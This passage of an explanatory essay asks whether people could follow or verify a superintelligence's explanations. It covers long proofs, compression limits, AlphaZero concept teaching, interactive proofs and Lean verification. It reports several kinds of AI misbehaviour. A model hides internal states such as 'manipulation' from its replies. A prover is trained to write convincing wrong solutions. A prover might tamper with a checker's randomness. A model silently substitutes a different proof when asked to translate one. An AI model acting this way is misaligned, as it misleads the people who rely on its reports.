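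Part of the explanation is short. Heule and colleagues found that every valid colouring of the numbers up to 7,824 gives 5,180 and 5,865 one colour, and gives 625 and 7,800 the other. Since 5,180² + 5,865² = 7,825², the number 7,825 can't share a colour with 5,180 and 5,865. And since 625² + 7,800² = 7,825², it can't have the other colour either. A schoolchild could follow this, but the only available explanation of why those four numbers must have those colours is the enormous search.

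Heule and colleagues say that, to a human, proofs of this type are "a giant heap of random information", and they leave open whether a human-readable proof exists. Adding detail to the existing proof would not make it readable. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes a rebuilt version of the proof that grew from 175 to 389 terabytes when converted to a more detailed format. The extra detail helped a computer check the proof but more than doubled the amount a human would have to read.

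### Whether a proof must be surveyable

Philosophers had already argued about a much shorter computer proof. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough for any flat map if no two neighbouring countries may have the same colour. They reduced the problem to well over a thousand arrangements of countries, and a computer spent more than a thousand hours checking them.

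In a 1979 paper, the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that a proof, as mathematicians had always understood the word, must be surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can go through it and see that it is correct. Nobody could do that with the computer's part of the work on the four-colour theorem. Tymoczko concluded that anyone who accepts the theorem has changed the meaning of "proof", because their belief depends partly on evidence that a machine works properly.

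Tymoczko imagined mathematicians on Mars who have a genius called Simon. Simon publishes ordinary proofs at first. Later he announces results whose proofs, he says, are too long for anyone else to follow, and the Martians come to accept "Simon says" as a justification. Tymoczko thought that an appeal to a computer has the same form, although people have better evidence that computers are reliable. A superintelligence that announced theorems without proofs that people could follow would be in much the same position as Simon.

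The philosopher Paul Teller replied in 1980 that people survey a proof to find out whether it is correct, but that surveying is no part of what makes it a proof. If every step follows, the proof is valid even if it is too long for anyone to read. Teller seems right, so a machine-checked proof can be good evidence for its conclusion. But people also read proofs to find out *why* something is true, and they still can't do that when a proof is too long.

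O. Bradley Bassler later distinguished local surveyability, where people can check the individual steps, from global surveyability, where they can grasp the whole. The wins by Troitsky's method are surveyable in both senses. A million people reading the triples proof could check its individual steps and still not grasp the whole.

### How short an explanation can get

A superintelligence might be able to shorten a long explanation until people could follow it. There is an exact measure of how far anyone can shorten a text, named after the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov. The Kolmogorov complexity of a text *x* is the length of the shortest program that prints *x* and then stops:

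K(*x*) = the smallest length of any program *p* that prints *x*.

A book that repeats "ha" a million times has low complexity, because a one-line program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. The exact complexity depends on the programming language, but switching languages changes it by at most a fixed amount, however long the text is.

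Most possible texts are like the coin tosses, and simple counting proves it. Suppose that both texts and programs consist of bits, each of which is 0 or 1. There are 2ⁿ texts of *n* bits. A program that saves more than 10 bits can have at most *n* − 11 bits, and the number of programs that short is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹¹ = 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ − 1.

Each program prints at most one text. So fewer than one text in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, can be shortened by more than 10 bits.

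The answer to a philosophical question can still be short. The calculation covers all possible texts, nearly all of which are gibberish, and an answer is not a random string. "Human beings exist to care for one another" is a short sentence, and a yes or no takes only one bit. A text that can't be shortened can also be easy to read, such as a telephone number that has no shorter description.

A text can have low complexity and still be hard to follow. The 200-terabyte proof has low complexity for its length, because a far smaller solving program can produce all of it. Heule and colleagues share a 68-gigabyte file from which anyone can rebuild the proof in about 13,000 hours of processor time. Similarly, the rules of chess fit on a page, while the partial eight-piece tablebase that Lichess' *Op1* announces takes up about 69 terabytes. The computer scientist Charles Bennett proposed a separate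 measure, logical depth, which is roughly the time it takes to compute a text from its shortest description. A person who received only the short program would still have to run it to get the text.

No program can calculate the Kolmogorov complexity of every text, so if a superintelligence claimed that its explanation was as short as possible, people would generally have no way to confirm it.

A more relevant result for short answers with long reasons is that some short theorems have only extremely long proofs. This is true in any consistent set of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, because no computable rule can take the length of a theorem and give a maximum length for its shortest proof. With such a rule, a computer could determine whether any given statement was a theorem by trying every proof up to the maximum length. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no computer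 can do this for every statement.

Nobody knows whether any truth about the meaning of life is like that. Philosophers do not usually start from agreed axioms, and most of their famous arguments fit on a few pages. They usually reject an argument because they doubt a premise, and a longer proof from the same premise would not help. But a machine might have a long argument *for* the premise, perhaps one comparing millions of cases, and people might be unable to follow it.

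### Yampolskiy's two claims

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks people will never understand some of what advanced machines do. *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2019) describes two impossibility results. Unexplainability means that, for some of a machine's decisions, no explanation is both completely accurate and comprehensible. Incomprehensibility means that, for some decisions, no human could completely understand any completely accurate explanation. These are nearly the same claim, but he uses the first to describe a limit on the machine and the second to describe a limit on its audience.

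He gives the example of a program that decides whether to approve a loan by weighing a hundred facts about the applicant. A list of all hundred facts and their weights would not help the applicant much. If the program reports only the two most important facts, it leaves out 98 others that contributed, and the decision could have been different without those 98.

A short explanation of the refusal could be inaccurate, but it need not be. Suppose the applicant is bankrupt, and the program refuses every bankrupt applicant whatever the other 99 facts are. "We refused because you are bankrupt" would then be short, clear and accurate about this decision, even though it leaves out most of the program. The example supports Yampolskiy only when a decision depends on many small considerations at once. He adds, plausibly, that a machine limited to explainable decisions would sometimes make worse ones.

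Yampolskiy also uses the counting argument. He says a useful explanation must be simpler than the whole model but keep everything relevant to the decision, and that some data cannot be shortened without losing information. This proves that such data exist, but not that any real decision depends on them. Even if the whole model cannot be shortened, a particular decision might depend on a small part of it.

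Another argument, from Yampolskiy, is that a human could never fully understand some possible minds, because a human brain has a finite number of possible states and those minds have far more. That would follow if understanding something required a separate brain state for each of its states. But a child who has learned to add understands infinitely many sums, because she has learned a rule that covers them all.

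He predicts a barrier at concepts that need an IQ above 250, since nobody has ever scored that high. But IQ tests compare people with one another. On the usual scale, 250 is ten standard deviations above average, so nobody in a population of eight billion should score that high, however clever people were in general. The number is therefore no guide to which concepts are too hard.

His last argument relies on a theorem by Kurt Gödel, which implies that any consistent set of axioms for arithmetic that a computer could list leaves some true statements without a proof. Yampolskiy matches a machine's decisions with statements about numbers, and explanations with proofs, and concludes that some decisions have no explanation. He accepts that the matching need not preserve what the decisions are about. That seems to defeat the argument, because someone could match the same decisions with easy theorems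 and conclude that they all have explanations.

These arguments don't prove their claims, but the claims could still be true. Yampolskiy allows that people might be able to follow a superintelligence if they had infinite time, and claims more modestly that they will fail in practice. That is much easier to believe, because people already fail to follow the 262-move win. But this failure doesn't show that following it is impossible, since someone may yet find a plan behind those moves, just as someone may find a readable proof about the triples.

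### When a simplified explanation is good enough

If the whole explanation is too long, a shorter one might be enough, as podcast host Lucas Perry suggested in the Future of Life Institute's *Roman Yampolskiy on the Uncontrollability, Incomprehensibility, and Unexplainability of AI* (2021). He said that parents often give children simplified explanations, and that good parents still act for their children's benefit. Yampolskiy agreed that a person could live under a wiser machine in the same way, but said this would mean giving up control. He added that simplified explanations would leave out more as the gap in intelligence grew.

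Perry's comparison works when the parents are good, and a child can't establish that from their explanations alone. The quality of the simplification matters too. Yampolskiy mentions that some parents say a baby comes from a seed and an egg, while others say a stork brings it. The first story leaves out nearly everything, but a child can add to it later, whereas a child who believes in the stork will have to start again.

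A person can test a simplified explanation by trying it on other cases. If a bank tells an applicant that it refused her loan because her debts were too high, she can ask whether it would have approved the loan if she had owed half as much. Suppose a superintelligence tells the retired ferry captain to restore his father's boat because he likes working with his hands. He can ask whether building a shed would do just as well. If it says no, liking to work with his hands can't be the whole reason. The rest of the reason might involve ten thousand small facts about his life, in which case the advice could be excellent even though the explanation was poor.

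A lot of honest work can also produce an explanation that is short, clear and wrong. ChessBase's *A Game That Outlasted the Day (4)* discusses an endgame in which a player with an extra pawn tries to get a second queen. Paul Keres, one of the strongest players of his time, analysed a similar endgame in detail and concluded that the defending king was safest on two particular squares. The Bulgarian player Minev, defending this kind of endgame against the world champion, Mikhail Botvinnik, moved his king to one of those squares and lost. Tablebases now show that the mistake cut the number of moves Botvinnik needed to force mate from 60 to 35.

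## Putting a machine's concepts into human words

A machine's reasons could be short but impossible to follow if they depended on a distinction people have no word for. People can use a distinction without having a word for it, though. A baker can tell by touch when dough is ready without being able to say what she feels.

A neural network, the kind of program behind chatbots and many chess engines, turns its input into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers, each of which calculates a new list from the previous one. Researchers often find that a concept corresponds to a direction, meaning a particular way of weighting the numbers and adding them up. A high total indicates that the concept is present. Training can favour any direction that helps with the task, whether or not a human language has a word for what it represents.

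Some of these directions match human words. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that researchers could accurately read many human chess concepts from its network. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85 percent accuracy in its early layers, but only 50 to 65 percent in deeper ones. They describe the deeper layers as drifting towards "alien representations". That may be right, but a low score shows only that the human concept was hard to find there. The deeper layers might contain better concepts, or they might mostly be selecting the next move.

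### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero had and people lacked, then tried to teach them to some of the world's best chess players. The researchers needed a way to find such concepts without knowing in advance what they were.

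They started with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 points apart on the standard rating scale, preferred different moves. Such positions probably call for something that the program learned late in its training. Before it moves, AlphaZero explores a tree of possible continuations. The researchers compared the line of play that it preferred with lines that it had considered and rated lower. At each step they recorded the network's numbers, and they searched for a direction *v* that satisfied

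*v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ for every step *t*.

Here *z*⁺ₜ is the list of numbers after *t* moves of the preferred line, *z*⁻ₜ is the list for a worse line, and the dot means multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. Suppose the lists had only three numbers, (2, 5, 1) for the preferred line and (2, 1, 4) for the worse one. A direction that counts only the second number would give 5 for the preferred line and 1 for the worse one. The real lists were far longer, with 16,384 numbers in one of the layers the researchers used. They looked for the direction with the smallest total weight, which tends to leave out numbers that don't matter. If a plan was meant to prevent something, they reversed the inequality.

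This method produced many candidates, including familiar ideas and some that applied to only one position. To find the useful ones, the researchers tested whether an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn them. They chose a version that picked the same move as the later version in fewer than a fifth of a concept's positions, then trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. It improved much more than a similar program trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This test removed 97.6 percent of the candidates.

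The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers tried to approximate each candidate direction by combining directions found in grandmasters' games, and then by combining directions found in AlphaZero's games. They kept a candidate only if AlphaZero's directions gave the closer match however many they combined. This removed 27.1 percent of the remaining candidates, so about 17 or 18 of every 1,000 original candidates would survive both filters. Even these might not have been new to people, because the filter compares games, and a grandmaster may know an idea but rarely get the chance to play it.

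The pupils were four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They next saw AlphaZero's best lines of play for the same puzzles, then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody described the concepts to them or told them which puzzles belonged together. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

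| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The four grandmasters' combined score rose from 13 of 52 to 24 of 51, or from 25 to 47 percent. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. The first grandmaster accounts for much of the gain, but the other three still improved from 13 of 40 to 19 of 39.

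In one puzzle, a grandmaster made a natural developing move, bishop to e3. AlphaZero moved the bishop further, to g5, so that Black would attack it with a pawn, and then retreated to e3. The detour takes an extra move, but the pawn's advance weakens the black king. White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and have the better position. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not moved. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before being taught it and two of four afterwards.

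Schut and colleagues describe this concept as exploiting the opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive purposes. That description would fit a lot of good chess, and they accept that it may not capture the concept. The grandmaster seems to have learned more from a few examples than anyone could from the description.

Four people are a very small sample, and the study had no comparison group that practised on other difficult puzzles, so the grandmasters may have learned to look for strange moves in general. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but reply that players this strong already look for moves that aren't obvious. The new puzzles may also have been easier. The researchers divided the puzzles at random, but with only four per concept in each round, luck could matter a lot. They call the result a proof of concept, which seems fair.

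They also taught only concepts that another program had managed to learn. The result is good evidence that some of a machine's unfamiliar concepts are teachable, but it is little evidence about the ones that the filters removed. The grandmasters could recognize the parts of what they learned, such as sacrifices and pawn weaknesses, even when the combination surprised them. These concepts are thus quite different from the ones that, according to McGinn, no human mind could form.

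### New words for a machine's concepts

Puzzles avoided the need for a shared language. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people will have to create one. They want new words both for human concepts that machines should learn and for machine concepts that people should learn. A good new word would be precise enough to be informative and general enough to reuse. People already coin such words among themselves, such as "doomscrolling".

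*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) tests a way to add such words to a language model. A model stores each word as a list of numbers. The researchers added a new word to Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small Google model, and started it with the numbers of an unrelated word such as "single". They then ended each of 700 questions with the request "Give me a … answer", with the new word in the gap, and paired each question with examples of the answers they wanted. Training adjusted only the new word's numbers until the model tended to give answers like the examples.

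They did this separately for seven kinds of answer, including short, flattering and wrong ones. On 100 new questions, the new words closed an average of 92 percent of the gap between the model's usual answers and the examples. The word for long answers did worst, at 36 percent.

The researchers then asked the model what the new words meant. It said that the word for wrong answers produced incomplete or incoherent answers, "like a digital shrug". It had learned the word only from examples, not from a description. To check such descriptions, the researchers put them into the request in place of the new word to see whether the model behaved the same way. Full descriptions, which a second model had condensed from the replies to twelve questions, closed 83 percent of the gap on average, compared with 39 percent for the best single-word synonyms.

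Gemma suggested an odd synonym, "lack", for a new word that produced one-sentence answers. When the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer" to various questions, the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median answer of Gemini-2.5-Flash, a larger Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym because it works on machines, but people see no apparent link between it and the new word's meaning.

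"Lack" does fairly well on the substitution test, but a human reader learns almost nothing from it. A description that passes the test may therefore be useful for controlling a machine without helping anyone understand it. If a superintelligence explained the meaning of life in ordinary English, some of its words could work like "lack", and a second machine that confirmed the explanation might be using them in the same peculiar way.

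The seven concepts were also already human ones. The study is evidence that a model can describe a word it has learned, which is easier than teaching people a concept they don't have. Another experiment used a concept closer to a machine's own. The researchers trained a word for answers that a Gemini model would rate as more probable than a reference answer, a quality with no everyday name. Gemma produced such answers 67 percent of the time when given the new word and 28 percent when given five examples instead. No human took that test, so we don't know whether a person could learn to recognize such answers.

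### Which internal states a model can report

Asking a machine to describe its concepts works only for those it can put into words. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) studied which internal states a model can put into words, using models that included Anthropic's own Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change to the numbers in one of the model's middle layers would affect how likely the model is to produce each word in its vocabulary, either immediately or later in the text. The researchers averaged these effects over a thousand passages, because a set of numbers might lead to a word in one passage for reasons peculiar to that passage. For any set of numbers from that layer, the lens gives a ranked list of the words they generally make the model more likely to say.

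When researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted to five. But the lens also showed "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the request nor the reply, along with "thoughts" and "consciousness". In safety tests, words such as "leverage" and "manipulation" appeared even when the model's reply did not openly mention any such plan. So a model does not always report the states it could report.

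Only a few of these words are strongly active at a time, and most of what the model represents lies outside them. When the researchers suppressed the reportable states, the model could still write fluently and make sense of its input, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. They compare this to global workspace theory in neuroscience, which holds that the brain makes a small part of its activity available for speech and deliberate thought. They take no position on whether the model has experiences. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) write in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that the work changed partly in response to their questions, so it had some outside scrutiny before publication.

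Complex reasoning, which presumably includes philosophy, depends on internal states that can be reported in words. This is encouraging for people who want to understand a superintelligence. But the experiment shows only that these states are necessary for such reasoning, and other states may also contribute much to it. A person can explain why she chose a house and leave out the smell of the hallway, which influenced her without her noticing.

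The lens is also poorly suited to detecting new concepts. Its basic form detects only single items in the model's existing vocabulary, usually words or parts of words, although the researchers have extensions for longer phrases. A concept with no name could show up at best as a mixture of related words. This makes the lens more useful for finding what a model has left unsaid than for finding ideas that nobody has had.

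### Writing for a weaker reader

A machine that has words for all its reasons may still explain them badly if its training rewarded correct answers but not clarity. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports this problem even in school mathematics. A model trained only to reach the right answer became very accurate, but people with limited time found its solutions hard to judge.

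Their remedy was a game between a large model, the prover, and a smaller one, the verifier. The prover plays two roles. In its helpful role, it earns a reward for solutions that are correct and convince the verifier. In its sneaky role, it earns a reward for solutions that are wrong and convince the verifier anyway. Each round has two steps:

1. The verifier practises telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, using work from both roles in earlier rounds.
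2. The prover practises convincing the new verifier, in both roles.

Because of the sneaky role, the verifier has to find features that a wrong solution can't easily copy, and the helpful prover has to supply them. Otherwise, the verifier could learn to accept anything that looked like a tidy solution.

Over the rounds, people became better at judging the helpful solutions, although the prover had practised only on a small model. This is promising for anyone who hopes a superintelligence could learn to write for human readers. But the clearer solutions were correct less often than those of the model trained only for accuracy, a loss researchers call the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the rates as about 60 percent and 80 percent. The same training also made the errors in the sneaky solutions harder for people to spot.

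Kim and Lee tried to avoid losing accuracy by dividing the work between two models. They first trained a solver only for correct answers, then trained a translator to rewrite its solutions so that a small verifier could check them. The solver was right on 57.0 percent of test problems and the translator on 56.9 percent, compared with 22.3 percent for a single model trained in the older way. The rewritten solutions became shorter and more structured, but Kim and Lee did not test them on people. They also used small, old models, and they suggest that the older method may have done badly partly because its model had no chance to reason before writing.

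The translator counts as faithful if its final answer matches the solver's, which it did 99.8 percent of the time. It can meet that standard without giving the solver's reasons. This hardly matters for a sum, since any valid argument will do. But if the advice to restore the boat rested on ten thousand small facts about the ferry captain, a translator could replace them with a neat argument about working with his hands, and he might accept the advice for a reason that played no part in the solver's answer.

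Kirchner and colleagues accept that a model can give a solution readers can check without an account of how it reasoned, or the account without such a solution. They think correctness matters more when the stakes are high. In mathematics, a checkable solution establishes correctness, so little is lost if the account is missing. But in philosophy, people who can't check a conclusion directly have to rely mostly on the reasons for it.

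### What would show that a pupil had learned

Prover-verifier games also need an answer key. Kim and Lee rewarded their translator for being convincing when the solver was right and penalized it for being convincing when the solver was wrong, which they could do only because they knew the answers. Hewitt and colleagues could count sentences to check whether a new word had worked. The grandmasters' answers to new puzzles could be compared with AlphaZero's solutions.

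Part of the grandmasters' test would carry over to philosophy. Suppose a superintelligence claims that meaningful lives share a feature we have no word for, and calls it "tharn". It describes fifty lives to the captain, tells him which are tharn, and asks him to sort fifty more. If he agrees with the machine on 45 of them, he has probably learned to use the word. To check whether tharn is just a new name for something familiar, he could sort the same lives by how much each person helped others and compare the results.

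Schut and colleagues suggest that pupils might learn more if they could try their own moves and see how AlphaZero responds. Similarly, the captain could change one fact about a life and ask whether the dictionary-maker's, for example, would have been more tharn if her manuscript had survived the fire. The answer might teach him more than another ten finished biographies.

The learner might still need unusual skill. Schut and colleagues chose grandmasters because they suspected that only top chess experts could pick up such concepts, and they think other pupils may need different teaching. It isn't clear who has comparable expertise in the meaning of life. If an ordinary person failed the test, they might lack the experience to learn the concept "tharn", or there might be nothing consistent to learn.

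Passing the test would show that he understood what the machine meant by "tharn", but not that tharn has anything to do with meaning. An astrologer's apprentice can learn to predict almost every time what his master will say about a new horoscope, even though the stars have no influence on people's lives. The grandmasters' scores also measured agreement with AlphaZero, but AlphaZero's concepts are worth learning because they help to win games. A life has no final result, like a win or a loss, that could show whether the machine's concept was worth learning.

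## Checking answers to questions that can be stated exactly

A man who can't tell two wines apart can still test a friend who says she can. He sends her out of the room, pours a glass from one of the bottles, and asks her which one it came from. If she gets it right twenty times in a row, he has good reason to believe the wines differ, even though they still taste the same to him.

In the 1980s computer scientists developed a mathematical version of this test, called an interactive proof, in which a weak checker questions a powerful prover and becomes nearly certain whether a claim is true. The checker doesn't have to learn the prover's concepts or follow its reasons. But the claim has to be formal, meaning that exact rules define what would make it true, as they do for "White can force a win from this position" but not for "White's position is beautiful."

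### Telling two networks apart

A network is a set of points with lines between some of them. Two networks are the same if relabelling the points of one gives the other. Six people holding hands in one ring and six people in two rings of three form different networks, even though everybody holds hands with two others in both cases. That difference is easy to see, but larger networks can be hard to compare. There are about 8 × 10⁸¹ ways to match the points of one sixty-point network with those of another, and nobody has found a method guaranteed to be fast for every pair of networks.

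If two large networks are the same, a machine can show people a matching, which they can check line by line. If the networks are different, there is no matching to show. Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson found a way for the machine to prove the difference anyway:

1. The checker secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two networks.
2. The checker shuffles the labels on its points and shows the result to the prover.
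3. The prover says which network the checker chose.
4. They repeat this with a new coin toss and a new shuffle each time.

If the networks really are different, the shuffled copy matches only one of them, and a powerful enough prover can always tell which. If they are the same, the copy could equally well have come from either, so even a superintelligent prover has to guess. Its chance of guessing right in all 20 rounds is 1 in 2²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576.

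The guarantee depends on keeping the coin toss secret. A machine that could break into the checker's computer, or predict its supposedly random choices, would pass every round. With a superintelligence, that is a much bigger worry than the one chance in a million.

The checker already knows the answer to each question it asks, so a correct reply doesn't show how the networks differ. After 20 rounds, it can be nearly certain that they differ without having any idea where.

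### Checking a sum without adding it up

Suppose a formula has a hundred variables, each of which can be 0 or 1. It then has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible inputs, far too many for a person to try. In December 1989 Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan found a way to check someone else's total of the formula's values for all of them. Their method, the sum-check protocol, also works on a formula small enough to do by hand:

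g(*x*, *y*) = *xy* + *x*.

The four values are g(0, 0) = 0, g(0, 1) = 0, g(1, 0) = 1 and g(1, 1) = 2, so the total is 3. The protocol uses arithmetic modulo 97, in which numbers go round like the hours on a clock with 97 hours. (None of the numbers below gets that far, but the wrapping matters for the guarantee, and so does the fact that 97 is prime.) The prover claims that the total is 3, and the checker tests the claim without adding the four values:

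1. The prover adds up over *y* alone and leaves the first variable open. Since g(X, 0) + g(X, 1) = X + 2X, it sends 3X. The checker puts in 0 and 1 and gets 0 + 3 = 3, which matches the claim.
2. The checker picks a random number from 0 to 96, say 5, and works out that 3 × 5 = 15. The prover must now show that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 15.
3. The prover sends 5Y + 5, which is g(5, Y). The checker puts in 0 and 1 and gets 5 + 10 = 15, as it should.
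4. The checker picks another random number, say 7, and the prover's last expression gives 5 × 7 + 5 = 40. The checker puts 5 and 7 into the original formula, gets 35 + 5 = 40, and accepts.

Suppose instead that the prover claims a total of 4. It can't send 3X, because that adds up to 3, so it might send 2X + 1, which gives 1 + 3 = 4. The checker picks 5 and gets 11, although the true value is 15. The prover now needs an expression that adds up to 11 and might send 9Y + 1, which gives 1 + 10 = 11. The checker picks 7 and gets 64. But g(5, 7) is 40, so the checker rejects the claim.

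The false claim would have passed if the checker had picked 1 in either round, because the false and true expressions agree at 1. The checker accepts only expressions for straight lines, and two different lines agree for at most one of the 97 numbers. In each of the two rounds, the checker therefore has at most a 1 in 97 chance of picking a number where they agree, so a false claim passes with probability at most 2/97, or about 2 percent.

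A larger prime makes the test much stricter. For a formula with a hundred variables that is as simple in each variable as this one, a prime near 2 × 10¹⁸ gives a bound of about one in 20,000 trillion. The checker would go through a hundred short rounds and calculate the formula's value once.

Sums are useful because logic can be turned into arithmetic. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, "*x* and *y*" becomes *xy*, and "not *x*" becomes 1 − *x*. Adding up a statement's values over every case then counts the cases in which it is true. For example, the claim that no red and blue colouring works for the numbers up to 7,825 becomes the claim that a certain sum is 0. With a large enough prime, a checker could in principle confirm this without reading any of the 200-terabyte proof.

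### What a strong mind can prove to a weak one

About two weeks after Lund and his colleagues announced the sum-check protocol, Adi Shamir proved exactly which questions such methods can handle. His theorem, usually written IP = PSPACE, is that two sets of questions are the same. IP is the set of questions on which a prover with unlimited computing power can convince a checker that has random numbers but only a reasonable amount of time. PSPACE is the set of questions that a computer could settle with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it needed longer than the age of the universe. "Reasonable" means growing no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square.

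Chess is an example, in a modified form. The theorem is about how difficulty grows, and ordinary chess has only one board size, so theorists generalise the game to boards of any size, with more pieces. They also limit the number of moves, say to the number of squares on the board. A computer could then find out who wins by trying every line of play in turn and remembering only the current one. This would take a very long time but little memory, so the question is in PSPACE. Without the limit, a game on a large board could last so long that no known method can find the winner with so little memory.

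Suppose a superintelligence says that White can force a win on a chessboard with a thousand squares on each side. This means White has a move such that, whatever Black replies, White has another move, and so on until mate. A position has value 1 if White can force a win from it and 0 otherwise. If Black can choose between two moves leading to positions with values *a* and *b*, White wins only if both are 1, so the value is *ab*. If White has the choice, one winning move is enough, so the value is 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). Combining these rules for every choice in the game gives one huge formula, whose value is 1 if White can force a win.

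The checker handles this formula much as it handled the sum. The machine sends a short expression for one choice, and the checker tests it, puts in a random number and moves on to the next choice. Extra steps between choices keep the expressions from getting too long. At the end, the checker does only one fairly short calculation from the rules of chess.

In the sum, the checker asked about 5 and 7, although the variables could only be 0 or 1. In the chess proof, 0 and 1 might stand for two possible moves, but 5 would not stand for any move. Almost everything the machine sends is about such meaningless cases. Someone who read the whole exchange would be nearly certain that White wins but would learn nothing about why, because the exchange contains no plan or sacrifice, and not even White's best first move.

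They could even win the game by asking the machine for a move, making it prove that the new position was still a win, and repeating this after each of Black's replies. Krabbé's complaint about the 262-move win would apply to every move they made.

The messages might still contain some information that people could extract. In the late 1980s researchers showed that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, any claim with an interactive proof also has a zero-knowledge proof, from which the checker learns only that the claim is true. A machine could therefore convince people that such a claim is true without revealing its reasons.

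The theorem assumes a prover with unlimited computing power, and an honest prover has to calculate the exact values of the expressions it sends. A real superintelligence might be very confident that White wins, much as a grandmaster is confident about a familiar endgame, but unable to do the calculations for such a proof. Later protocols let a machine prove that it carried out a particular computation correctly, with little more work than the computation itself takes.

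Some formal questions are also outside PSPACE, and a single prover can't settle those for a weak checker in this way. Two provers who can't communicate can prove more, because the checker can compare their answers, as detectives do with suspects in separate rooms. The same branch of theory inspired a method called debate, in which two AI systems argue against each other before a weaker judge.

### Proofs that software can check

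A machine that has an ordinary proof can skip the questioning and write the proof down for software to check. A proof assistant, such as Lean, reads definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language and accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A small core program does the final checking, and people who trust this program don't have to read the proof or trust whoever wrote it.

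One example is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are spread out. It concerns the inputs for which a certain function gives 0. The ones that matter all lie in a strip, and Bernhard Riemann suspected that they lie exactly on its middle line. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a proof that he had found with Anthropic's Claude. He released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that computers can check, without an ordinary paper. A day later, independent mathematicians announced that several checking programs had accepted every step.

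People thus had excellent evidence for the answer before mathematicians in general could explain it, though Alpöge described some of the main ideas in a letter. thezvi, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him as expecting others to simplify the argument massively.

According to Understanding AI, the proof could be wrong only if all the checking programs had unnoticed bugs. That is nearly right, but someone also has to check that the theorem in the file is the Riemann hypothesis. The risk of a mismatch is small here, because the hypothesis is short and mathematicians have long agreed on its wording, but in other cases it is the main risk.

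Suppose a bank wants to prove that its customers can never be overdrawn. Its programmer defines a balance as deposits minus withdrawals and uses the proof assistant Lean to check that no balance is below zero. If he has defined the amounts as natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), Lean will accept a one-line proof, because its subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 = 0. The theorem is correct, but customers may still be overdrawn. No proof assistant could detect that the bank had proved the wrong thing, because that depends on what the bank meant.

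### When the checked proof is a different proof

The proof that Lean checks can also differ from the one that people read. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives a simple example, using the theorem that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. A user gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a written proof that factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², and asked for the same argument in Lean. That factoring is wrong, because when *x* is 0 the original expression equals 1 and the factored one equals −1. The model produced a Lean proof that used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and Lean accepted it. The theorem is true, but anyone who took Lean's acceptance as confirmation of the written proof would have been mistaken.

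They found similar mismatches in a much more important proof. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that smooth solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down after a finite time. It published the proof as a paper and in Lean. One estimate in the paper uses four extra derivatives (a measure of how smooth a function is), while the closest estimate in the Lean version needs five. Elsewhere, the two versions reach different bounds by substantially different arguments.

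Bastounis and colleagues make no claim about whether the paper is correct. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and that OpenAI accepts that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. So the result is probably true, but mathematicians who want to know why have been studying a text that Lean never checked.

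This happens because a model that translates a proof into Lean keeps revising its attempt until Lean accepts it, and Lean doesn't compare the result with the original. If the original argument is wrong, only a different argument will pass. If the Lean proof were translated back into English, someone would have to check that translation too. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no computer program could resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing. Their claim is about all possible texts, so it doesn't rule out people carefully comparing a particular paper with its Lean version.

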